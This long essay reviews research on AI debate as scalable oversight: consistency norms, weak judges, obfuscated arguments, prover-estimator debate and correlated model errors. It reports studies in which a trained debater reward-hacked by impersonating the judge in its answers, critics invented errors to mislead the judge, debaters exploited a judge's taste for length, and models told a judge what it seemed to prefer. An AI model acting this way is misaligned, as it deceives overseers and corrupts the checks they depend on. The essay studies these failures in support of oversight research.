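bhauth objected that a rule against changing one's position on "sub-arguments" is ill-defined. Alice might say that an express passport takes two weeks, and then use this to argue that she can book a flight, reserve a hotel and join a tour. If a copy says that it takes three weeks, has she contradicted herself once or four times? If the penalty depends on the number of contradictions, she can reduce it by combining her claims. And if several arguments depend on the same premise, one mistake about that premise may cost her more than several unrelated lies.

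bhauth also pointed out that good arguments for opposite conclusions should disagree about many things along the way. If one model argues for Alaska today and for Bali tomorrow, it will probably say different things about passports, prices and the weather. If it had to keep the same position on all of them, it could only make the same points both times and add a different conclusion at the end.

This last point is a strong objection to requiring a model to be consistent across opposite roles. It is a weaker objection to cross-examination by copies, which only compares answers from copies arguing for the same side in the same debate, so the model can still argue for Bali in a later debate.

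The problem of counting remains. A judge could avoid it by treating any contradiction that affects the disputed claim as decisive, but then an honest debater could lose because one copy made a mistake. Shah referred bhauth to earlier work on debate and cross-examination, but didn't propose a way to count.

### Debaters that don't care about winning

A debater that does not care about consistency may still want to win. If so, the penalty for contradictions gives it a reason to avoid those the judge is likely to see, and to look for contradictions in its opponent's answers. After training, it will probably keep doing both as long as it thinks the verdict matters and someone may check. If the judge stops questioning copies of the debater, the debater has no reason except habit to stay consistent.

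The threat of losing has no effect on a debater that doesn't care about winning. Training can still change it, because the algorithm makes behaviour that earned a high reward more common, whether or not the debater wanted the reward. A debater that contradicts itself in only some debates should therefore become more consistent, but if it behaves the same way every time, the algorithm has no better behaviour to strengthen.

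This pressure ends when training does. After that, announcing a new penalty to a debater that doesn't care about winning won't change what it says. But the judge can still penalize it by rejecting its claims, just as the host could give away Nora's chair, and this can protect the person who asked the question.

This protection requires someone to find the contradiction, and in a debate that is mainly the opponent's job. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20. Bob could show that she has counted 9 as a prime, but he doesn't care who wins, so he agrees with her or talks about something else. The judge may then accept Alice's false claim, even though a good protocol would have let Bob expose it. Soundness in debate covers everything Alice might do, but it assumes that Bob plays well.

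If Bob looks for mistakes in only 30% of debates, the judge has to find them alone in the other 70%. Running the debate again with two more opponents would help if each decided independently whether to look, since all three would skip the search in only 34% of debates. But if all three are copies of the same model, they may skip it in the same debates.

A debate can work if the debater who is wrong doesn't care about winning, but not if the second debater, who should expose the error, doesn't care. Single-prover protocols avoid this problem because the verifier does the checking. In debate, developers have to give the second debater a motive to attack errors, or train it to attack them without one.

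### What happened when researchers trained debaters

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), tested whether competition improves training when the judge is weaker than the system it judges. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one AI model provides the reward for training another. The danger is reward hacking, where the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

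The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. Alice solved a problem, Bob criticized her solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct, without seeing the true answer. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the comparison without debate, Alice submitted her solution directly to the judge.

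| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no debate | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. That improvement was only two percentage points, but without Bob, Alice's accuracy also fell after its peak while her reward kept rising. She had learned to add comments to her solutions that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. With debate, she didn't develop this habit and her accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because developers wouldn't know when to stop training on a task without known answers.

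The experiment didn't specifically test contradictions. Bob often won by pointing to a step Alice had skipped or not justified, and the judge decided only whether her answer was right. But the experiment provides evidence about motives. One version of Bob's instructions told him to act as an "Honest Broker", confirm correct solutions and criticize only serious flaws. Another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, the reward had overridden the instruction to be fair, and he behaved the same way under both versions, rarely conceding and sometimes quibbling about the wording of the problem.

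Rewards also overrode instructions to mislead. In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong final answers. At first she did, sometimes clumsily, and in one case she wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training continued, she stopped following the instruction, and her accuracy rose to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs. This happened with and without debate, although the judge remained more reliable with debate.

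They also told Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, in runs where they had weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob invented arithmetic errors, and training didn't correct this. The judge often believed him and became less reliable, but Alice's accuracy reached roughly the same peak, perhaps because solving the problem was still her easiest way to win.

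These results suggest that a debater doesn't need good intentions at the start for training to improve its answers. But Kenton and colleagues describe an instruction to mislead as a relatively mild test. A model may more easily drop an instruction that lowers its reward than an aim it acquired in earlier training, and they didn't test such an aim.

Their evidence about an unmotivated opponent is more limited. In preliminary runs, they either allowed the debaters to draw or used a critic that didn't learn during training. The results were about as good as training without debate, or worse, and they concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Allowing draws probably reduces Bob's incentive to attack, but a critic that doesn't learn may fail because it can't keep up with Alice, rather than because it lacks the motivation to win. None of the runs included a capable critic that didn't care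 about winning.

Too much motivation also caused trouble. Without a length limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer, and he soon won almost every debate because the judge preferred long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debaters probably learn to exploit the judge by default.

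They also tested how easily Bob could learn to argue well for the truth. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones accurately when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So even if an honest strategy exists and the model can identify the correct solutions, training may not quickly make that strategy win.

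### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

An honest debater might have another advantage if models argue better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) about 300 scenarios, five times each, and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the scenarios and discarded more than half of them, leaving 145, because at least one model's answer changed.

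The researchers next told a model that it would have to persuade a judge whose personality they had designed to clash with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge. When the models could choose which side to defend, they often switched to the one the judge seemed likely to prefer. They switched much less often when they knew nothing about the judge. This is what one would expect from a strategic agent, though it doesn't show that the models had changed their minds about the dilemmas.

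All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own measured beliefs. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned personality and was instructed to be objective. Carro and colleagues take this result as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing which side the debater believed, it rated the ones *against* the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison holds for AI systems.

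A simpler explanation for the difference in persuasiveness is that the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. When both sides presented their arguments simultaneously, the judge chose the same position about 84.5% of the time within each scenario, whichever models were debating, so it seems to have had opinions of its own. The four debaters also had some opinions in common. For example, they all put obeying the law above keeping a promise whenever the two conflicted. If the judge agreed, a model defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief too, and would have won more often even if it argued no better.

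Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of belief is weak and that an AI judge may not behave like a person. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether persuasive debaters led the judge to the truth. Even if models argue better for what they believe, that helps the judge only when their beliefs are true.

### Do norms of consistency apply to language models?

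Debate can work even if the debaters don't follow a norm of consistency, but we can still ask whether they should. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she fails to meet a standard that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no standard of rationality applies to it.

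Hofweber and colleagues' answer depends on how developers have trained the model. A language model first learns to predict how text continues. It may build a representation of the world as it learns, but the purpose of that representation is to predict text. A false representation that predicts well serves that purpose, whereas a false belief is defective. They conclude that a model with only this initial training generally has no beliefs. Such a model also learns from text by millions of people who disagree with one another, so it may represent its data accurately and still be incoherent.

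Further training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states may acquire the purpose of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues think they can then count as beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so a norm of consistency applies to the model's beliefs. The argument assumes that the model's internal states represent the world at all, which is controversial. Hofweber and colleagues also mention the worry that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false.

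They don't discuss debate, but their reasoning raises a difficulty for it. If the purpose of a model's internal states comes from what developers reward, training it only to win debates may give those states the purpose of winning. A useful falsehood would then fulfill its purpose, as a false but predictive representation did before. Whether the norm applied would depend on whether the model kept the purpose it acquired from training for truthfulness, or on whether the judge was good enough that a debater could win only by being truthful.

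Even when the norm applies, it is hard to tell whether a model is violating it. Suppose a model says both that a drug is safe and that it isn't. It may have failed to be coherent, or it may have learned accurately from sources that disagree. Hofweber and colleagues recommend training models from scratch on artificial text whose coherence researchers can control, to separate these explanations.

They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim. One asks the model whether the claim is true, then divides the probability that it says yes by the total probability that it says yes or no. If it would say yes 60% of the time, no 15% of the time, and otherwise avoid the question, its degree of belief is 0.60/0.75, or 80%. One can then measure its belief in the opposite claim and check whether the two figures add up to 100%.

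Hofweber and colleagues say that this measure doesn't work for models that have learned to lie, because it relies on what a model says when asked. A debater trained to win may have learned to lie. If it says yes to both a claim and its negation, the judge has two answers that can't both be true, but can't conclude from them that the debater believes both, or either.

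## Can a weaker judge find the contradictions and weigh them correctly?

A judge can count a contradiction against a debater even if the debater doesn't care about consistency. But the judge may miss the contradiction, notice it and give it no weight, or penalize the debater for a harmless difference as if it were a contradiction.

Suppose half the claims a judge hears are true. Debaters contradict themselves in 10% of debates when they defend a true claim and in 50% when they defend a false one. In 40% of debates, whether the claim is true or false, a debater also words the same point in two ways, such as "dog" and "canine". The judge accepts a claim unless she thinks its defender has contradicted himself.

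| Judge | Accepts true claims | Rejects false claims | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every real contradiction and nothing else | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Misses 60% of the contradictions | 96% | 20% | 58% |
| Sees them all and ignores them | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Also counts harmless differences in wording | 54% | 70% | 62% |

The debaters behave the same way in every row, so the differences come entirely from the judge. If she gives contradictions no weight, she does no better than chance, however carefully she reads. In a debate that relies on contradictions, the judge has to apply the norm of consistency well, even if the debaters don't. She doesn't have to follow it herself, since a program that counted contradictions accurately would do just as well.

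### Contradictions in long conversations

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates tests for AI judges. Each test is a pair of conversations in which a user asks an AI assistant about a document, such as a machine-learning paper or a company's annual report. One conversation is sound, and the other contains one flawed reply from the assistant. The judge has to say which conversation is better, which reply is flawed and which of seven kinds of flaw it has. One kind is self-contradiction, and the others include evasion, invented answers and refusing to answer a question that the document answers.

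The contradictions are subtle. The assistant might call something "the primary factor" and later treat it as one of several. The model that wrote the conversations had instructions to word the later reply differently, so that a reader would have to compare the two replies to notice the contradiction. In the sound conversation, the assistant may change its view as long as it says what changed and why, so a judge who objected to every change of mind would sometimes object to the sound one.

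Tang and colleagues tested 21 models as judges. On 94 of the 96 self-contradiction pairs that passed their automatic checks, at least one judge got all three answers right and at least one didn't. This split doesn't show that contradictions are especially hard to spot, because the judges also split on 141 of 145 unnecessary refusals, which were among the easiest flaws to catch. They give no success rate for self-contradictions alone.

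The four lowest-rated judges labelled many of the self-contradictions as evasion, as they did with several other flaws. Tang and colleagues suggest that weak judges have more trouble classifying a flaw than noticing that something is wrong. This mislabelling could matter in a debate, because a debater accused of being vague can clarify what it meant, while one that has contradicted itself has to withdraw a claim.

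Explaining the norm to a judge may not help much. Claude Opus 4.7 came eleventh, so the researchers studied its mistakes and rewrote its instructions in four ways. Some versions included a reminder that a contradiction about a side issue still counts. None of the four made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6 was with the original instructions, though these scores cover all seven flaws, not just contradictions.

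RankJudge tests judges on conversations. This is easier than judging a debate because the judge knows that exactly one reply is flawed, but harder because nobody points out the flaw. In a debate, a good opponent would quote the two conflicting statements side by side.

### When an opponent helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests how much an opponent helps a weaker judge. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the strong model argued for its solution without a critic.

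The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in grids. The researchers scored each judge by averaging how well it identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones (a measure called macro-F1), so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
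|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 points |

The critic helped in the top three pairings, although the gain in the first fell to 7.3 points when the models had simpler instructions. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

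Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, if the critic named an input on which a program gives the wrong output, the judge could work through the program with that input. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge. The judge also checked the solution much less often once there was a critic, and treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarize. Similarly, if Tom told the host that Nora had contradicted herself, the host might note that Tom disagreed with Nora without looking at what she had said.

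This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The researchers also chose tasks with answers that a computer can check, and they don't claim that the same would be true of other tasks, such as creative writing.

In the three successful pairings, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. But the critics were free to agree with a solution, and nobody had trained them to win or told them to mislead the judge. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues did tell theirs to mislead the judge.

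Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, before the first model could contradict itself in a reply. The critics therefore probably helped by finding errors in the solutions rather than by drawing their opponents into contradictions.

### Judges who start with an opinion

A judge who already has an opinion may also have to give it up. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and several AI judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

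The experiment also required each debater to stick to one general view of the topic. For example, a debater might have to argue that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s was about exploratory research, and so argue consistently as if no such aircraft had ever flown. The researchers thought that without this rule, both debaters might drift towards the same position and express it in different words.

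| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who heard from a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement among people who read a debate is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false view of the topic, and the judges had only two statements to choose from. A judge who abandoned their first answer and tossed a coin would have been right 50% of the time, so 57.6% is a modest result.

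The title's contrast between people and AI models is also less clear than it sounds. These two AI judges were right about 85% of the time before the debate, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. GPT-5.2 did improve, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Across more than 40 experiments with AI judges, the results ranged from significant gains to losses, and most fell far short of the improvement among people.

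After the debate, some judges answered a different question about the same topic, which tested whether they brought their other beliefs into line with the one they had changed. For example, a judge who now accepts that the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft should also accept that an accident in 2000 could have involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that carries over, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test.

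Combining human judges' answers by a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges' answers improved accuracy significantly. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than an incorrect one, even when the judges with the correct answer had been more confident. In more varied panels, those in the minority gave up incorrect answers more often.

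How a case is argued can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that a style of argument designed to exploit common biases can shift people's verdicts towards the side that uses it, whether or not that side is right.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A good judge with a capable critic can still fail if the critic doesn't know what to point to. Suppose Alice claims that a certain number with 600 digits is prime. Bob knows it isn't, because quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding any of them. For example, if an odd number *p* is prime, then dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder isn't 1, so 8,051 can't be prime, but the test doesn't find its factors, 83 and 97.

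Alice argues that her number has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he picks a half, she divides it in two again and makes the same claims about each part. When the number is the product of two large primes, nobody knows a practical way to find those primes. If Bob guesses at each step, his chance of picking a half that contains a factor ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

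This is an obfuscated argument, a long argument that is wrong somewhere although neither debater can say where. Barnes and her colleagues described the problem in 2020, after human debaters had produced such arguments about physics. It defeats each of the methods for catching a debater that depend on finding the flaw:

- Halving the argument doesn't help, because Bob doesn't know which half to dispute. When Alice lied about the number of primes up to 20, he could count them himself.
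- A step challenge doesn't help, because he can't name the wrong step.
- Copies of Alice would all say that there are no factors in whichever range he asked about, so their answers would never conflict.

Bob can still tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. He is right, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument. If Bob presents a proof that his test is reliable, Alice can reply that one of its steps must be wrong, though she isn't sure which. The judge may check a few steps of each argument and find no errors.

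In this example, the judge might reason that factors are known to be hard to find, so Bob's failure to find one means little. The judge may have no such clue when the argument is about physics or public policy. An expert might distrust an argument because she has seen many like it go wrong, but be unable to justify her distrust to the judge.

If Alice divides the range into many small parts, Bob is in much the same position as the author in the preface paradox. He can then show that one of her claims is false, but only to someone who already accepts his test.

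### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, who defends an answer. Bob is the estimator, and his only task is to say how likely her claims are. The debate works roughly like this:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob says how likely the claim is to be true.
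2. Alice says whether his probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. She divides the claim into a few smaller ones.
4. Bob says how likely each combination of the smaller claims is.
5. A scoring rule compares his first probability with what his new ones imply. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points from Bob on average. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points.
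6. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with larger stakes. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice is honest and Bob says her true claim is only 30% likely. She says this is too low and splits the claim into two smaller claims that must both be true. If Bob then admits that each is 90% likely and that they are independent, his answers imply that the original claim is 81% likely. This contradicts his first estimate, and he is penalized for it.

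Bob can avoid the loss by saying there is only a 30% chance that both are true. But then he has to give at least one of them a probability of 65% or less. Alice chooses that one and again says his probability is too low. If he keeps doing this, he eventually gives a low probability to something a person can check. The stakes increase each round, so if Alice is honest, she wins more when Bob finally has to tell the truth than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

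Now suppose that Alice is dishonest and divides the range of possible factors into ten parts. Bob says that exactly one part contains a factor, and that each part is equally likely to contain it. He therefore gives each of her ten claims a 90% chance of being true, and gives no chance to all ten being true. These estimates are consistent, just as each of ten lottery tickets can have a 90% chance of losing when one of them must win. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will probably choose a part that doesn't contain one. Bob's estimate for that part is wrong by only 0.1. If she divides it into ten again, he will be wrong by at most 0.01. She has almost nothing to gain, and Bob wins without finding the factor.

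Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell, on average, in which direction they are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can achieve this with a limited amount of computation beyond what Alice uses. However, the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round, so Alice has to divide each claim into only a few smaller ones.

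In this protocol, the human judge doesn't have to notice any contradictions, because the scoring rule automatically compares the probabilities given by Bob, the estimator. The judge answers only one small question at the end. Consistency still matters, but the rules apply it to Bob's probabilities, and the prover has a motive to look for any conflict in them.

### The need for stable arguments

The main drawback of this approach is that it can reject a correct argument. If Bob can express a little doubt about each step, an honest argument that depends on every step may look as weak as an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims don't create a large doubt about the conclusion.

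The number ρ measures how stable an argument is. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of changing from its correct answer, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Reversing ten of the favourable results would leave 30 on each side, so there would be no majority. If we choose those ten at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of changing, while the conclusion is certain to fail. The conclusion is therefore four times as likely to fail as any one favourable result is to change, so ρ is 4.

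An argument with ten steps that must all be correct is less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 10. With 100 steps, ρ would be 100.

The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average score of 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of levels she divides the argument into. With three levels, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. To keep a dishonest prover below such a small score, Bob has to make very precise estimates, and his work grows with the square of the precision he needs.

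The protocol needs stability only for completeness. It remains sound without it, because an estimator can still defeat a false claim when the argument for that claim is unstable. But the defender of a true claim loses if every argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because no judge could tell such an argument from an obfuscated one. They also think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right.

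That is reasonable for a review of medical studies, where the evidence overlaps. It is less reasonable for a law like Robert Moses's, where one bad phrase is enough, or for software, which can fail because of one bad line. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover could supply enough overlapping tests that no single test is decisive, but the equivalent for a law is harder to see.

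The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can correctly answer every smaller question that comes up, which is a strong requirement for someone who knows the answer mainly from experience. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

### Letting the debaters settle the disagreement

Another way to make the judge's work easier is to let the debaters change their answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two models that have given different answers to a question. In each round, both look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and decides.

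On three sets of expert-level questions, the judges were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. In some conditions the improvement was as large as 27.5 percentage points. Ordinary debate seems to have given these judges almost no help, since the researchers focused on questions where one of two answers was right, and guessing would be right about half the time.

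The method may be less useful with a better judge. Suppose the models come to agree on the right answer in 50% of cases and on the wrong one in 20%, and still disagree in 30%. The judge accepts any answer they agree on, and is equally accurate on every disagreement she has to decide.

| How often the judge decides a disagreement correctly | Right after a debate | Right after the models try to agree |
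|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 77% |

With these invented figures, the two weaker judges are right more often when the models try to agree, but the best judge is right more often when they keep arguing. When the models agree on a wrong answer, she accepts it, though she would usually have caught the mistake if one of them had kept defending the right answer. Jiang and colleagues prove a related result, that trying to agree is at least as good as debate when the judge is weak enough and the models estimate their own chances of being right reasonably accurately.

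The models also have to respond honestly to what they find. A model that noticed a contradiction in its own argument and didn't care would keep its answer, and the judge would have to decide as before. A dishonest model could do more damage by persuading an honest one to adopt its answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions, and say that debate and their own method are similarly vulnerable if one model is dishonest. But their method may be more vulnerable than debate, since the honest side in a debate can't switch to the wrong answer, so the judge always hears that somebody disagrees.

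## Is an answer that passes every consistency test true?

Nora could remove her contradiction by falsely denying that she promised to go. Her claims would then be consistent, but one would be a lie, and Tom couldn't detect the lie by comparing her claims with each other.

A judge who hears no contradictions may be listening to an honest debater or to one with a well-prepared false story.

Philosophers have long asked whether coherent beliefs are likely to be true. They usually count beliefs as coherent only if the beliefs are consistent and support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that modern coherence theorists typically say that coherence makes a belief justified, not that it makes the belief true.

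The old objection to treating coherence as proof of truth is that careful fiction is coherent too. In a good detective novel, the wound matches the knife, the knife comes from the butler's pantry, and the butler has debts, but none of it happened. The novelist could write an equally coherent version in which the cook did it. Two newspaper reports of a real murder will probably contradict each other somewhere, but a reader who wants to know about real murders should still prefer them to the novel.

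### Witnesses who agree

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 how coherence can still be evidence. He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. One witness alone would not be very convincing, but it would be surprising for them all to arrive at the same story if they were all wrong. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* discusses a version in which the witnesses all say that Smith committed the crime.

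Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. Each witness names the culprit 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Two independent witnesses both name Smith, which could happen in two ways:

- Smith is guilty and both witnesses are right. If he is guilty, the probability that both name him is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.
- Someone else is guilty and both witnesses happened to pick Smith. For any one other culprit, the probability of this is (0.4/9)², or about 0.002. There are nine other possible culprits, which gives a total of about 0.018.

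All ten suspects were equally likely to be guilty at the start, so we can compare these numbers directly. The probability that Smith did it is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.018), or about 95%. A third independent witness who named him would raise it to 99.6%.

If the second witness only repeats what the first said, the probability stays at 60%. There are also cases in between, where the second witness sometimes copies the first and otherwise judges independently.

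| How often the second witness copies the first | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|
| Never | 95% |
| 10% of the time | 87% |
| 50% of the time | 70% |
| Always | 60% |

Independent witnesses seldom make the same mistake, so even if the second witness copies the first only 10% of the time, copying accounts for most of the cases in which both name the wrong person.

Lewis also thought that each witness needs some credibility of their own. If both witnesses choose a name at random, each is right 10% of the time, and they are still right only 10% of the time when they agree. So his reply doesn't make the detective novel credible, because the novel's sentences all come from one author who isn't reporting anything, and their agreement doesn't make them more likely to be true.

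Roche argues in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that this doesn't refute the coherence theory of justification. Coherentists deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, but they can still accept that each belief has some credibility of its own, which is all the argument from witnesses requires.

### Copies that make the same mistake

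In cross-examination by copies, the isolated copies aren't independent witnesses in Lewis's sense, because they have the same training and may have learned the same mistakes from it. They are more like people who have never met but have all read the same false newspaper report.

Suppose every copy of a model gives the correct answer to 60% of questions and the same learned wrong answer to another 30%. On the last 10%, the copies guess and give different answers. The copies then agree on 90% of the questions, and two thirds of the answers they agree on are correct. Asking a thousand copies instead of ten would not raise that fraction, whereas a thousand independent witnesses to a crime would make the culprit's identity practically certain.

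In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) had eight models answer questions from the American law school entrance exam five times each, then took each model's most common answer to each question. This made no meaningful difference to accuracy, as would be expected if a model's mistakes were mostly the same each time. However, the five best models had little room to improve, since they already scored at least 97% on a larger set of questions.

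Using different models should help, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

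Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and one being wrong on a question makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong on it. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, they would be right in 87% of the cases where they agreed. If their answers match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, that falls to 79%. The real figure would probably be lower still, because models tend to find the same questions hard.

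Nearly all language models make some of the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. These questions had ten options, so if the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong ones, about 23% of the models would have picked the most common wrong answer. On one question, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did.

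An AI judge can share these mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. This is worrying for AI debate, which relies on a judge weaker than the debaters. But the judge in this test only compared answers, whereas in a debate, a debater could give it a reason to doubt its own.

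*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when reports are accurate and the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater is still free to choose what else its arguments convey.

### Tests without an answer key

Consistency tests are attractive when nobody knows the right answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using them to supervise AI systems that outperform people. The tester doesn't have to know any single answer, only how the right answers to several questions must be related. For example, if a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of its forecasts is wrong.

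Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, on 200,000 generated positions without pawns or castling. Rotating or reflecting the board in such a position makes no difference to who is winning, so Leela's rating should stay the same. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its ratings of different versions of the same board differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Letting Leela search eight times as many moves before each rating cut failures across the study's tests by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

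Testing positions at random also missed many failures. An algorithm that searched for positions on which Leela would contradict itself found up to nine times as many of the more serious failures. So a program that passes a random test may still fail when an opponent chooses the questions. Despite its contradictions, Leela plays better than people who would never make these particular mistakes.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been *worse*. This is a mistake, whatever the right decision was. However, a system that denied bail to everybody would always pass the test. Fluri and colleagues say that passing such checks is not a reason to trust a model completely, because the checks can easily miss mistakes.

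### Consistent forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether more consistent models are also more accurate. They checked whether language models' forecasts followed ten rules of probability, such as the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, much as Tom profited from betting against Nora. A model failed a check if its forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Nora's 60% for rain and 60% for no rain would score about four times that limit.

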